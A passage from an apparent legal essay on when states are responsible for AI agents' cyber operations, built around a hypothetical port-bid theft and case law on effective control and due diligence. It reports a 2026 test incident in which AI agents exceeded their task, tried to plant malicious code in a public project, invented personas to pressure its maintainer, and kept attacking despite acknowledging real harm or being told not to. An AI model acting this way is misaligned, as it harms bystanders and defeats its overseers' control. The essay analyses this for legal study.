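
Even if the copying in Version B is the ministry's act, the ministry has done wrong only if the copying also breached an international obligation. Obligations differ in whether they require knowledge, intent or carelessness.

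A state commits genocide only if the people acting for it intend to destroy a group, so a software fault alone cannot amount to genocide. The ban on attacking civilians is more disputed. Some lawyers think it implicitly allows for honest and reasonable mistakes about the target, while Gaeta thinks that for many such rules a mistake makes no difference to whether the state has broken them. If a state's autonomous weapon hits a market by mistake, the state may escape responsibility on the first view, even though the strike was its own act, but usually won't on Gaeta's.

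In the port case, a treaty that forbade the two states to enter each other's commercial networks would make Version B a breach, whatever the ministry intended. Under a rule against knowingly stealing trade secrets, whether it was a breach would depend on what the officials knew, because the agent's outputs are not the ministry's knowledge. If the agent wrote in its log that the password-protected server was off limits and then entered it anyway, the log would be evidence about the software. It would also be important if an official had read it in time, but on its own it wouldn't show that anyone in the ministry knew.

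### An agent run by the British government

In July 2026 a government body lost control of an agent in this way. The UK AI Security Institute tests powerful models for dangerous abilities, and its *Incident Report* describes what happened during a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

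The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 separate actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

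No one had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

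The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is clearly a state organ. Under the instrument argument, the attempted attack on the software project was therefore an act of the United Kingdom, even though British officials did not want it and did not know about it until their own staff discovered it. Attribution only identifies the state that has to answer for the act. It is much less clear whether Britain broke any obligation. The attempt failed, and many states think a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty only if its effects are serious enough. Britain has maintained since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for a cyber operation to break.

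If the law treated the agent as an actor, the incident would raise questions about its "state of mind". Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and often stated that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested how much those statements mattered in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the model's own summary of its work so far and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

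After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds, but even after 16 it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm.

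A defence lawyer could misuse the original logs, because the model's repeated statements that the targets were simulated look like evidence of an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often had poor grounds for those statements. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers use such tools. Even an honest mistake could help a state only if a human official had made it. The institute's staff had made a different mistake. They had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and, as UK AISI acknowledges, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

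The experiments may make it harder for the next organisation to claim that its agent's behaviour was a surprise. A ministry that runs a similar agent in 2027 can look up how often such agents attack bystanders, and can learn that a written prohibition does not always stop them. Gaeta makes the related point that if a soldier uses an autonomous weapon that has already hit the wrong targets, criminal law might even treat the next error as intended.

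### Which person is using the tool

Calling an agent a tool means that some person or organisation is responsible for using it, but several may have been involved in its use. National courts have begun to deal with this problem, and they have not all held the same party responsible.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard from a man who had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply after buying his ticket, which was wrong. Air Canada refused the discount and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 800 Canadian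 dollars. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions, but few defendants have put the claim that a program acted for itself so directly. (California has since barred a similar defence by statute.)

It was easy to decide which party was responsible there, because the airline put the chatbot on its own website and the customer had only asked it a question. The decision was harder in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for users inside their password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the new issue was whether an agent's actions could count as "access" by its developer.

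Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in March 2026 a trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and its customers' permission made no difference. There was some precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where, as Mondaq summarises it, the Ninth Circuit held that a website can shut out a third party even if users have willingly given that party their passwords.

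On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Its opinion describes the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court reasoned that the software could not "access" anything in the statute's sense and that, on the facts before it, the user did the accessing, not Perplexity. The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that might expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent.

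The result depended largely on how the product worked. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. According to *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the court concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on both the user and Perplexity. That description could have supported either side. Perplexity's servers worked out each step, but the user had started the task on their own computer and in their own account, and the court treated Perplexity as the supplier of the tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, agrees that users operate the Assistant.

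The decision gives much less guidance when those features are absent. The agent in the port case runs on rented servers, enters a network where its user has no account, and may work for days on a single instruction. In the UK institute's test, an agent created its own accounts. The court's phrase "however advanced the Assistant currently is" suggests that a more independent product might get a different analysis. The court also limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in this statute, and expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users. He suggests that a provider's help could, at some undefined point, make the provider the actor in law.

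The court also did not make a final finding on liability. It was deciding whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an injunction, and it returned the case to the trial court. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026).

Neither decision binds an international tribunal, and the cases differ in that Air Canada deployed its chatbot to serve the public, while Perplexity's users directed the Assistant to do their own tasks. Still, both decisions attribute the software's actions to somebody who put it to work. The same approach points to the ministry in Version B, even if a foreign company supplied the model and ran it on its own servers. The ministry chose the task and started the agent, and the company may have known nothing about the port.

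An agent may also hand part of its task to other agents. If the ministry's agent starts five instances of itself and one of them copies the files, officials are still using all five. The answer may change if the agent hires a service run by another firm, because a second organisation, with its own staff and choices, is then between the ministry and the port.

Version C has a contractor in that position. The contractor's agent copied the files, so the copying is the contractor's conduct, even if nobody at the contractor expected the agent's method. To decide whether it is also the ministry's conduct, a court would apply the effective control test to the ministry's dealings with the contractor, not to the agent. If the ministry had told the contractor which files to get, showing that it never had access to the agent's controls would not help it.

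## Instruction, direction and control by a state

In Version C of the port case, the ministry can truthfully say that a contractor ran the agent. That gives it an initial defense, because a state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do. The main exception is Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, under which private conduct becomes an act of the state if the people behind it were "in fact" following the state's instructions, or if the state was directing or controlling them.

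Because Article 8 uses the words "in fact", paperwork does not decide whether a state is responsible. The International Law Commission requires a real link between the state and whoever did the act, whether or not governments usually perform that kind of task. A group needs no particular legal form either. Kubo Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) quotes a description of a Chinese "information-warfare militia unit" that might also be a university IT department, an advertising agency and an online gaming clan. A contract that calls the contractor "independent" would therefore not protect the ministry.

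### Three separate grounds

The Commission's commentary describes instruction, direction and control as alternatives, any one of which is enough. But it defines none of them and mostly treats direction and control as one idea. Mačák uses the drafting history to separate them. In 1974 Roberto Ago proposed a rule for people acting "on behalf of" the state, which would have required proof that the state had appointed them to the task. James Crawford, who later took over the drafting, thought an express order to do something unlawful would be very hard to prove. His 1998 draft added people under the state's "direction and control". The drafting committee changed "and" to "or" so that a claimant would not have to prove both.

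A state gives an instruction when it decides that something should be done and tells a private party to do it. Mačák gives the example of a government that tells a university's IT department to flood a chosen target with internet traffic. The university must be subordinate to the government at that moment, though accepting the job and doing it can be enough to prove this. Sharing the government's aims or answering a public appeal is not sufficient. In 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini called on young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States, and students then seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not accept that the appeal had authorised the seizure.

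Iran became responsible for the occupation after its leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Under the general rule in Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Chatham House distinguishes this from mere support or endorsement. Article 11 would probably not apply to a ministry that studied the stolen bid in private while denying any part in the theft, because the ministry would have acknowledged nothing.

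Direction is the least studied of the three grounds. Mačák reads it as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate party without ordering each act. Threats or inducements, including payments, are typical evidence of it. Mačák's example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most observers trace to the United States and Israel. Several teams reportedly wrote separate parts of it, probably without knowing its overall purpose, and some of them may have come from organised cybercrime. Mačák thinks their sponsors' guidance was too continuous to count as "instruction" and too loose to count as "control". If that is right, a state can direct people who do not know what they are helping to do. That could include a contractor whose staff have little idea how their AI agent is getting its results.

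Control has caused most of the litigation, because courts have disagreed about how much of it a state must have.

### The contras and the United States

In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, rebels who fought the government of Nicaragua and also attacked civilians. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice and argued that American control made everything the contras did an American act.

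In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that American support for the contras did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. The court first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect one of its organs. American aid had been crucial, but the contras kept fighting after Congress stopped military aid in 1984, so their dependence was not complete. The United States could still have been responsible if it had controlled the particular operations in which the contras abused civilians, but Nicaragua had to prove "effective control" of those operations. Money, training, supplies and even general control over a dependent force were not enough, because the contras could well have committed the abuses without American control.

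The CIA gave the contras a guerrilla warfare manual that included advice on "neutralising" local officials. The court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, but it did not attribute any killings that followed to the United States.

The United States still lost the case, because arming and training the rebels was its own conduct and breached the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The court also held it responsible for mining Nicaragua's harbours, because people paid by the United States had laid the mines under the supervision of American agents. A sponsor can therefore be responsible for supporting a proxy without being responsible for what the proxy does with that support.

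### One army before two courts

The looser test came from the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes against non-Serbs in north-western Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges could succeed only if the war was international, which depended on whether Yugoslavia still controlled the Bosnian Serb army after officially withdrawing its own forces. In 1999 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal decided that effective control was too strict a test for an organised armed group. They required only "overall control", meaning that a state financed or equipped the group and also helped to plan or coordinate its operations. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the state had ordered any particular crime.

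The judges reasoned that an organised group has a chain of command and rules, so a state that controls the group as a whole can be taken to control what its members do. They did not extend the looser test to individuals or to groups without a military structure. They found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

The same army killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia's claim against Serbia over this and other atrocities was the first by one country against another under the Genocide Convention, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007). Serbia had financed the army and paid some of its officers. But the International Court of Justice (2007) found that the Bosnian Serb leaders were not completely dependent on Serbia, because they had made some strategic choices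 of their own. The court also found that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed or effectively controlled the massacre.

The judges accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for deciding whether a war is international. They rejected it as a test for state responsibility because it stretched the connection between a state and the acts it is responsible for "almost to breaking point". They did find that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide, but awarded Bosnia no compensation for it.

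| Test | What the state must do | What fell short | What met the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | Dominate the group so fully that it is merely the state's instrument | The contras, who fought on without American military aid; the Bosnian Serb army, whose leaders made some of their own strategic choices | Neither group |
| Effective control | Direct or control the specific operation in which the wrong occurred | Funding, training and supplying the contras; Belgrade's support for the army at Srebrenica | Neither group |
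| Overall control | Finance or equip an organised armed group and help plan or coordinate its operations | Financing and equipping alone | Yugoslavia's role in the Bosnian Serb army in 1992 |

Complete dependence is the hardest test to meet, but it has the widest effect. A completely dependent group counts as a state organ under Article 4, so the state is responsible for all the group's official conduct, including acts that violate orders. Under the effective control test, the state is responsible only for the operation it controlled.

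### Whether the threshold is too high

Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in *Tadić*, continued to defend overall control after the 2007 judgment. He objected that the International Court of Justice had never shown that state practice supported its stricter test, and that the test raised serious problems of evidence. Under that test, a state that arms a group and helps plan its campaigns can avoid responsibility by leaving the details of each operation to the group.

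Evidence is even harder to find in cyber operations. Mačák gives the example of the Russian Business Network, a crime group that reportedly enjoyed official patronage for years. Even if all the reports were accurate, that patronage would not amount to effective control. Chatham House adds that judges developed the present rules for proxies who fought with guns and tanks, which mostly only states could supply. Hackers can buy their tools cheaply. Some critics therefore want to apply the overall control test to cyber operations, or an even looser test of "soft control". In 2013 Peter Margulies proposed "virtual control", under which a state that had funded or equipped a group would have to show that it was not responsible for the group's cyberattack.

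The point about guns and tanks is a better argument for a different test than for overall control. If proxies no longer need a state's weapons, a state can use them without supplying any, and the Yugoslavia tribunal counted supplies towards overall control. Choosing targets or timing would be better evidence of the state's role. Overall control also might not cover Version C, because the tribunal confined it to groups organised on military lines. Mačák doubts that loose hacker collectives would qualify. A company fits the tribunal's reasoning better because it has managers who can give orders, but it is not a military group.

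Mačák defends the strict test mainly because a looser one would make false accusations easier. A government could blame a rival for any hacker the rival had once paid, and the quarrel might escalate. AI agents strengthen this objection. A ministry might hire a security firm for lawful testing, and the firm's agent might stray into a foreign network, much as the UK AI Security Institute's agents strayed in July 2026. Under virtual control, the ministry would have to prove its innocence because it had paid the firm. But the ministry would have the contract and perhaps the agent's logs, while the port operator would have neither, so it may be fair to make the ministry produce them. That duty would address the imbalance without changing the test for control.

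The Commission's commentary describes control as "a matter for appreciation in each case", and some lawyers take this to permit a lower threshold for cyber operations. Mačák replies that states have shown little sign of accepting one. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations, also kept the effective control test. Chatham House expects any change to take years, because some states benefit from the present difficulty and would resist a change. A court hearing the port case now would almost certainly apply the effective control test.

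### Money, tools and goals

If the ministry in Version C only pays, it is in the same position as the United States with the contras, and the theft is not its act. It would probably still not be responsible if an official had also mentioned the port operator as an interesting target, since Chatham House notes that suggesting targets is not enough by itself. A detailed contract could change this. Samuli Haataja's chapter in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) draws on Hannah Tonkin's work on private military companies. Tonkin looks at whether the state set the specific goals, played the decisive part in planning and supplied the equipment. If the contract lets the company decide how to work, other evidence is needed to prove control.

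In the next case, the ministry supplies the agent. According to the Tallinn Manual, a state that gives malware to a group does not have effective control over the group's later use of it. The same is probably true if the ministry hands over an agent and has no further involvement. But if the ministry keeps the agent on its own servers and its officials help run it, the officials may be using it themselves. The instrument argument would then apply, and attribution would not depend on Article 8.

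The contractor might also be a shell company with no staff, other customers or purpose beyond running the ministry's agent. Crawford took four questions from *Nicaragua* for identifying complete dependence:

- Did the state create the body?
- Did the state do more than train and finance it?
- Did the state actually exercise complete control?
- Did the state choose or pay its leaders?

A shell company could meet all four. Haataja applies the same reasoning to a state that gives software legal personality to distance itself from what the software does. If the software is completely dependent on the state, its separate status in domestic law makes no difference.

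These relationships also change over time. Chatham House notes that Russia's defence ministry took direct charge of many of the Wagner Group's African operations after the mercenary company's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023. A court would therefore have to examine the contractor's relationship with the state on the day its agent copied the files, which may differ from the relationship when it signed the contract.

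The ministry's role is more serious if it writes the agent's goal and the contractor enters it unchanged. "Copy the bid files from the port operator's server" is an instruction, so there is no need to prove control as well. "Find out what the port operator will bid" is a harder case. Crawford thought that a state that gives open-ended instructions may be responsible for acts that are incidental to the task or conceivably within its terms. Mačák agrees that a state takes a risk by being deliberately vague, but still requires the instruction to show that the state wanted to authorise the unlawful conduct. An official who expected a summary of press reports would not have authorised a break-in.

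The answer depends partly on how broadly a court defines the operation. The 2007 judgment required instructions concerning each operation in which violations occurred. The ministry gave instructions to learn the bid, but nobody there gave instructions to break in, so the requirement is met only if the court treats the break-in as a means of carrying out a broader operation to learn the bid. A contract that paid for intrusion software or stolen passwords would support that broader definition, because the ministry would have bought the means of breaking in along with the research.

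Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a contractor a clear instruction is also responsible for unauthorised conduct that was "really incidental to the mission", but not for conduct clearly beyond it. The Tallinn Manual describes a company under a state's effective control that routes an operation through a server in a third country because the planned route has failed. The state is responsible for that detour, but if the company also takes a business competitor's data from the server, the state is not responsible for that. By the same reasoning, copying the bid files would serve the ministry's mission, but copying the port's customer list for the contractor to sell would not.

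A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the agent's software sends to the model on every turn. That repetition does not amount to direction, because it does not create a continuing relationship between a ministry and a contractor. If officials write the prompt once and never return to it, they have given a single instruction, and what it covers depends on its wording. General advice on getting past security might count for no more than the CIA's manual did, although a model is more likely than a rebel to act on every line. If officials rewrite the prompt during the operation to tell the agent to stop reading press releases and try the file server, they are directing it in the ordinary sense.

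The prompt might also forbid break-ins. That would help a ministry linked to the theft only by its instruction, because the agent would have acted against that instruction. It would help less if the ministry had effective control of the whole operation. The Tallinn Manual takes the view that the state is then responsible for acts essential to the operation, even when the company ignored its directions. Some lawyers also ask whether a state accepted the likelihood that its proxy would go too far, and the experiments with Mythos 5 make it harder for a state to deny that it did.

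### Control when nobody chose the steps

Mačák reads the court's judgments on effective control as requiring a state to control the course of action in which the wrong occurred, but not each wrongful act. If effective control meant choosing each step, no state could have it over an AI agent's work. In Version C, for example, neither the ministry nor the contractor chose the agent's steps.

Haataja states a stricter rule, that the state must control every specific wrongful act, but reaches a similar result. Haataja argues that the state is responsible for everything the software does if the state had effective control over the contractor when the contractor programmed and launched the software. The reasoning is that software can only pursue the goal people gave it, so its autonomy changes how people are connected to the results but doesn't remove the connection.

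That reasoning suits Stuxnet, whose makers had written its behaviour into the code. It is less convincing for an agent that reads a document halfway through a task and changes its plan. But the conclusion can stand without it. Soldiers on a raid also improvise, yet a state that planned the raid, picked the target and supported it throughout would control it even if nobody in the capital knew which door the soldiers would use.

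With an AI agent, people make most of their choices before the work begins, when they set the goal, tools, permissions and limits. If a ministry sets all of these for a theft and a contractor only starts the program, the ministry has as much control over the operation as any human, and arguably more than the contractor. No international court has ruled on such a case. A cautious court might follow the international lawyer Stefan Talmon, who thinks that for an operation to count as a state's own act, the state must be able to control how it begins, proceeds and ends. The ministry would then have controlled the beginning but perhaps nothing else, and the theft would remain the contractor's act.

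The legal researcher Nuno Marques argued in March 2026 that a state which deploys AI in cyberspace should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not it intended them. If a ministry ran its own agent, this standard would weaken the excuse that it did not expect those effects. In Version C the contractor deployed the agent, so the port operator's government would first have to link the contractor to the ministry under Article 8.

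### Watching, stopping and approving

If the ministry can read the agent's log as it works and can stop it with one command, but never does, *Nicaragua* suggests that this power alone does not make the state responsible. The United States could have threatened to withdraw its aid from the contras, but the court did not accept such potential control as a reason to hold it responsible for what they did. The Tallinn Manual includes the power to order a halt in effective control, but combines it with the power to make the parts of the operation happen, which a ministry that can only stop the agent lacks.

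A stop button is still more than the power to withdraw aid, because a stop command can end a particular theft in seconds, whereas losing funds may weaken a rebel group over several months. But if no official opened the log, the unused button resembles the aid that the United States could have cut. If the contractor had agreed to continue unless the ministry objected, and an official watched the agent reach the password prompt and said nothing, that silence was a form of permission. Without such an agreement, the official only knew about the theft, and knowledge does not amount to control, although it may trigger a separate duty to prevent harm.

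This gives a ministry a reason not to look at the log. A rule that counted the power to stop an agent as control, even if nobody used it, would remove that reason. The rule would have to be narrow, because a government can in principle shut down almost any company on its territory, and the International Court of Justice has never treated that general power as control over what the company does. For example, the rule could cover a stop command built into the agent, but not the ministry's power to have the police close the contractor's office.

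Approving the target is the strongest of these facts. Suppose the agent finds five servers that might hold the bid and cannot enter any of them until a ministry official picks one. This may not be effective control, because Mačák would also look for a state role in the planning and support throughout the operation. But the port operator's government doesn't need to show control. The International Law Commission treats private conduct as the state's own when the state in fact authorised it. An official who picked the port's server authorised the intrusion, even if the contractor built the agent, rented servers for it and started the program.

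Much would then depend on what the official's screen showed. Approving "port operator" as a research subject does not authorize entry to the operator's server. If the request did describe the entry, the official could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that four hundred requests came in that afternoon and there was no time to read them, because the ministry set up the approval step and the contractor was entitled to rely on the answer.

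## What a state owes when control cannot be shown

Suppose the port operator's government can prove that the ministry in Version C paid the contractor, but not that it instructed, directed or controlled the theft. The theft is then the contractor's act. The ministry's state may still be responsible if it failed to prevent the theft, under the duty of due diligence, or if it later claimed the theft as its own, under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles. Article 16 covers a state that knowingly helps another state to do wrong.

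### Mines off the Albanian coast

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines or, alternatively, of conniving with Yugoslavia, whose ships Britain thought had laid them, but it could prove neither claim. The International Court of Justice (1949) held Albania responsible even though it could not establish who had laid the mines.

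The court refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled its own waters. But Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the court concluded from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government knowing. Albania therefore had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. A lookout post reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing. The court based the duty to warn partly on a general principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

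Albania was at fault for failing to warn about the mines, not for laying them. The court still held it responsible for the explosions and the resulting damage and deaths, and found that it owed Britain compensation. A state that breaches its duty of due diligence may therefore have to pay for harm that began with someone else's act, at least when a warning could have prevented it.

### Influence over people abroad

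The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Serbia had a duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, even though the town is outside Serbia, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serbs through close political, military and financial ties. Under the Genocide Convention, a state with such influence must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide. It does not have to succeed, but it is responsible if it manifestly fails to take steps that might have helped. Serbia did not know for certain that genocide was coming, but it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and it did nothing to prevent it.

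Bosnia received no compensation for this breach because it had not shown that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre. Causation would be easier to prove in Version C if the ministry could stop the contractor's agent with one command. But the duty in the Bosnian case came from a treaty about genocide, and no comparable treaty covers commercial theft. The port operator's government would do better to rely on the contractor's presence in the ministry's country.

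Japan has addressed a similar case. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions, Japan holds that a state must act if it receives a credible warning that a group it supports on its territory may be involved in a cyber operation with serious consequences. The state must use its influence over the group to prevent the operation.

### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

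In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. One says that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology. Chatham House notes that, under the group's report, states also must not use proxies to commit such acts and should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not do so from their territory. A 2021 report added that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or someone has notified it in good faith, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026).

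Governments disagree about whether a binding rule stands behind the voluntary norm. Some of the positions that CCDCOE has collected are as follows.

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Binding, including when a state should have known of the activity but did not | Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Czech Republic, Sweden, Costa Rica, African Union |
| Binding | France, Germany, Japan, Italy, Estonia |
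| No binding rule established | United States, United Kingdom, Israel, New Zealand |
| Still studying the question | Canada |

Britain argues that states would not have called the norm voluntary if they already accepted it as law. Israel objects to basing the duty on environmental law, because a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas most of cyberspace is private. Estonia replies that without the duty, victims would be defenceless whenever they could not establish who was responsible for an attack.

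The American position is closer to the other side than the table suggests. The United States denies a general obligation, but says that a state "must take reasonable steps" once it is notified of harmful activity from its territory. Whether the duty is binding still matters, because only a breach of a binding duty entitles the victim to reparation or countermeasures. If the norm is voluntary, the port operator's government can only protest or take other lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats.

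Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that states can owe a duty of care without having accepted a special cyber rule, because existing international law contains a patchwork of protective duties. A government that rejects a general cyber rule may, on this view, still owe such a duty under human rights law or the laws of war. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced a first report in 2026 and is seeking examples of state practice for the next, so an authoritative answer may be years away.

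### Agents on rented servers

If the contractor in Version C rents its servers in another country, that country's government (the host state) may know nothing about the theft. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, its control over its territory does not prove that it knew. It has notice once the port operator's government sends it the servers' addresses and evidence of the intrusion. The Netherlands believes a victim may then ask the host state to shut the servers down, whether or not any state was behind the attack. Austria considers it a breach to reject such a notice and refuse to investigate. The host state could order the hosting company to suspend the account and preserve its records, and tell the victim what it found.

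Albania had almost two hours to send a warning, but an agent may copy files in minutes. A notice that arrives the next day is too late to stop the theft, though it can still help save the evidence. Longer operations leave more time. Lee describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days, mapped 21 government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. A host state warned on the first day could have prevented much of this.

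Without a notice, the victim would have to show that the host state should have known about the attack. Norway thinks this is more likely when attackers use well-known, easily detected malware than when they use something new and sophisticated. An agent that adapts its methods to each target will often be harder to detect, so this standard may seldom help the victim when the host state suspected nothing.

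The ministry's own state would find it harder to plead ignorance, because the ministry is a state organ and what its officials learn in their work counts as the state's knowledge. An official who watched the agent reach the port's password prompt knew about the intrusion and may have been able to stop it. If nobody opened the log, the answer depends on whether the duty requires actual knowledge or also covers what the state should have known. A court might well find that the ministry should have known, since it had paid for the work and could read the log. New Zealand says that any binding duty should require actual knowledge, which would let the ministry protect itself by not looking.

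Harm may be the weakest part of the port operator's case. The Netherlands, Norway and the Czech Republic apply the duty only when the victim state suffers serious adverse consequences, and Denmark excludes minor disruption. The harm need not be physical, but a company that loses some bid files might miss out on a contract without much effect on the country. The operation must also infringe a right of the port operator's state, and whether spying does so is disputed. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had stopped the port's cranes.

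### A company's model and an open one

The contractor's agent might run on a model rented from a company in yet another country. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy agents on their territory, and that this duty covers both malfunction and misuse. It also warns that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, but an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

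If the company runs the model on servers in its own country, its government is in much the same position as any host state, because each step of the theft passes through its territory. Knowing that some customers misuse AI models would probably not oblige the government to act against this contractor. It would need to know, or have reason to know, about this contractor in particular, and it would usually depend on the company for that information. Anthropic has disclosed such misuse, but not every company does. The government could require its companies to report serious cases, which would cost it far less than monitoring their customers itself.

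Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, proposes that states carry out their due diligence by regulating the companies that supply cloud services and computing power. The rules could require these companies to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend some customers. The requirements would increase with the danger, the provider's knowledge and its control over the computing. Luo does not claim that the companies themselves owe a general duty under international law.

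Governments can do far more than this. Csernatoni and Pawlak reported in July 2026 that an American export-control directive had required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A government with such powers cannot easily claim to be helpless. But due diligence requires only reasonable steps, and switching off a model for everyone because one contractor had misused it would be unreasonable if suspending the contractor's account would be enough.

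The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then has no account to suspend. Investigators may not learn which model the attackers used. The Israeli firm Dream investigated the attack on Taiwan and could not identify the model. The developer's government can do little about a copy running abroad, so the main responsibility for acting would fall on the state where that copy runs.

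Before publication, the developer's government could require tests of the model's hacking ability, or delay the release until the developer had added safeguards. The best legal basis for a duty to take these steps is probably the obligation to prevent significant harm across borders. Costa Rica extends that obligation to non-physical harm caused through computers, even if the underlying activity is lawful. Israel's objection is stronger here because a government loses oversight of an open model as soon as people download it. A government would be most exposed to a claim if tests had found that a model could break into foreign networks by itself and it had let the developer publish the model anyway. Even then, a claimant would have to connect that decision to a particular attack, which strangers might have carried out years later.

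### Surveillance and weak states

A broad duty of due diligence could encourage mass surveillance. Governments afraid of missing a hostile agent might inspect internet traffic or the instructions people give their AI systems. The burden could also fall on the countries least able to bear it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* points out that attackers often route their operations through states with weak cyber infrastructure.

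The usual view is that states must make reasonable efforts but need not guarantee a result. The 2021 United Nations report does not require states to monitor everything on their networks. Austria, Norway and Costa Rica also reject a general duty to monitor, and Austria adds that the duty to make reasonable efforts does not excuse human rights violations. The African Union limits the obligation to what is feasible with the means a state has. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical ability to respond to an operation it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew.

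This reply is convincing when a notice triggers the duty, because even a poor country can act on a letter identifying a particular server, and doing so requires no spying. It is less convincing when a state can be at fault for what it should have known, since a government that fears blame for missing something has a reason to increase surveillance. Lower expectations for weak states also give attackers a reason to rent servers there. Austria would require every state to have a minimum level of cyber capacity, but someone has to pay for it, and the African Union stresses international help.

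A duty to act once notified, combined with a requirement that hosting companies keep basic customer records, would probably avoid the worst of both problems. It would seldom stop a theft that takes minutes, but would make it harder for the contractor to reuse the same servers.

### Helping another state

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. The International Law Commission's examples of such help include financing the act and providing an essential facility for it.

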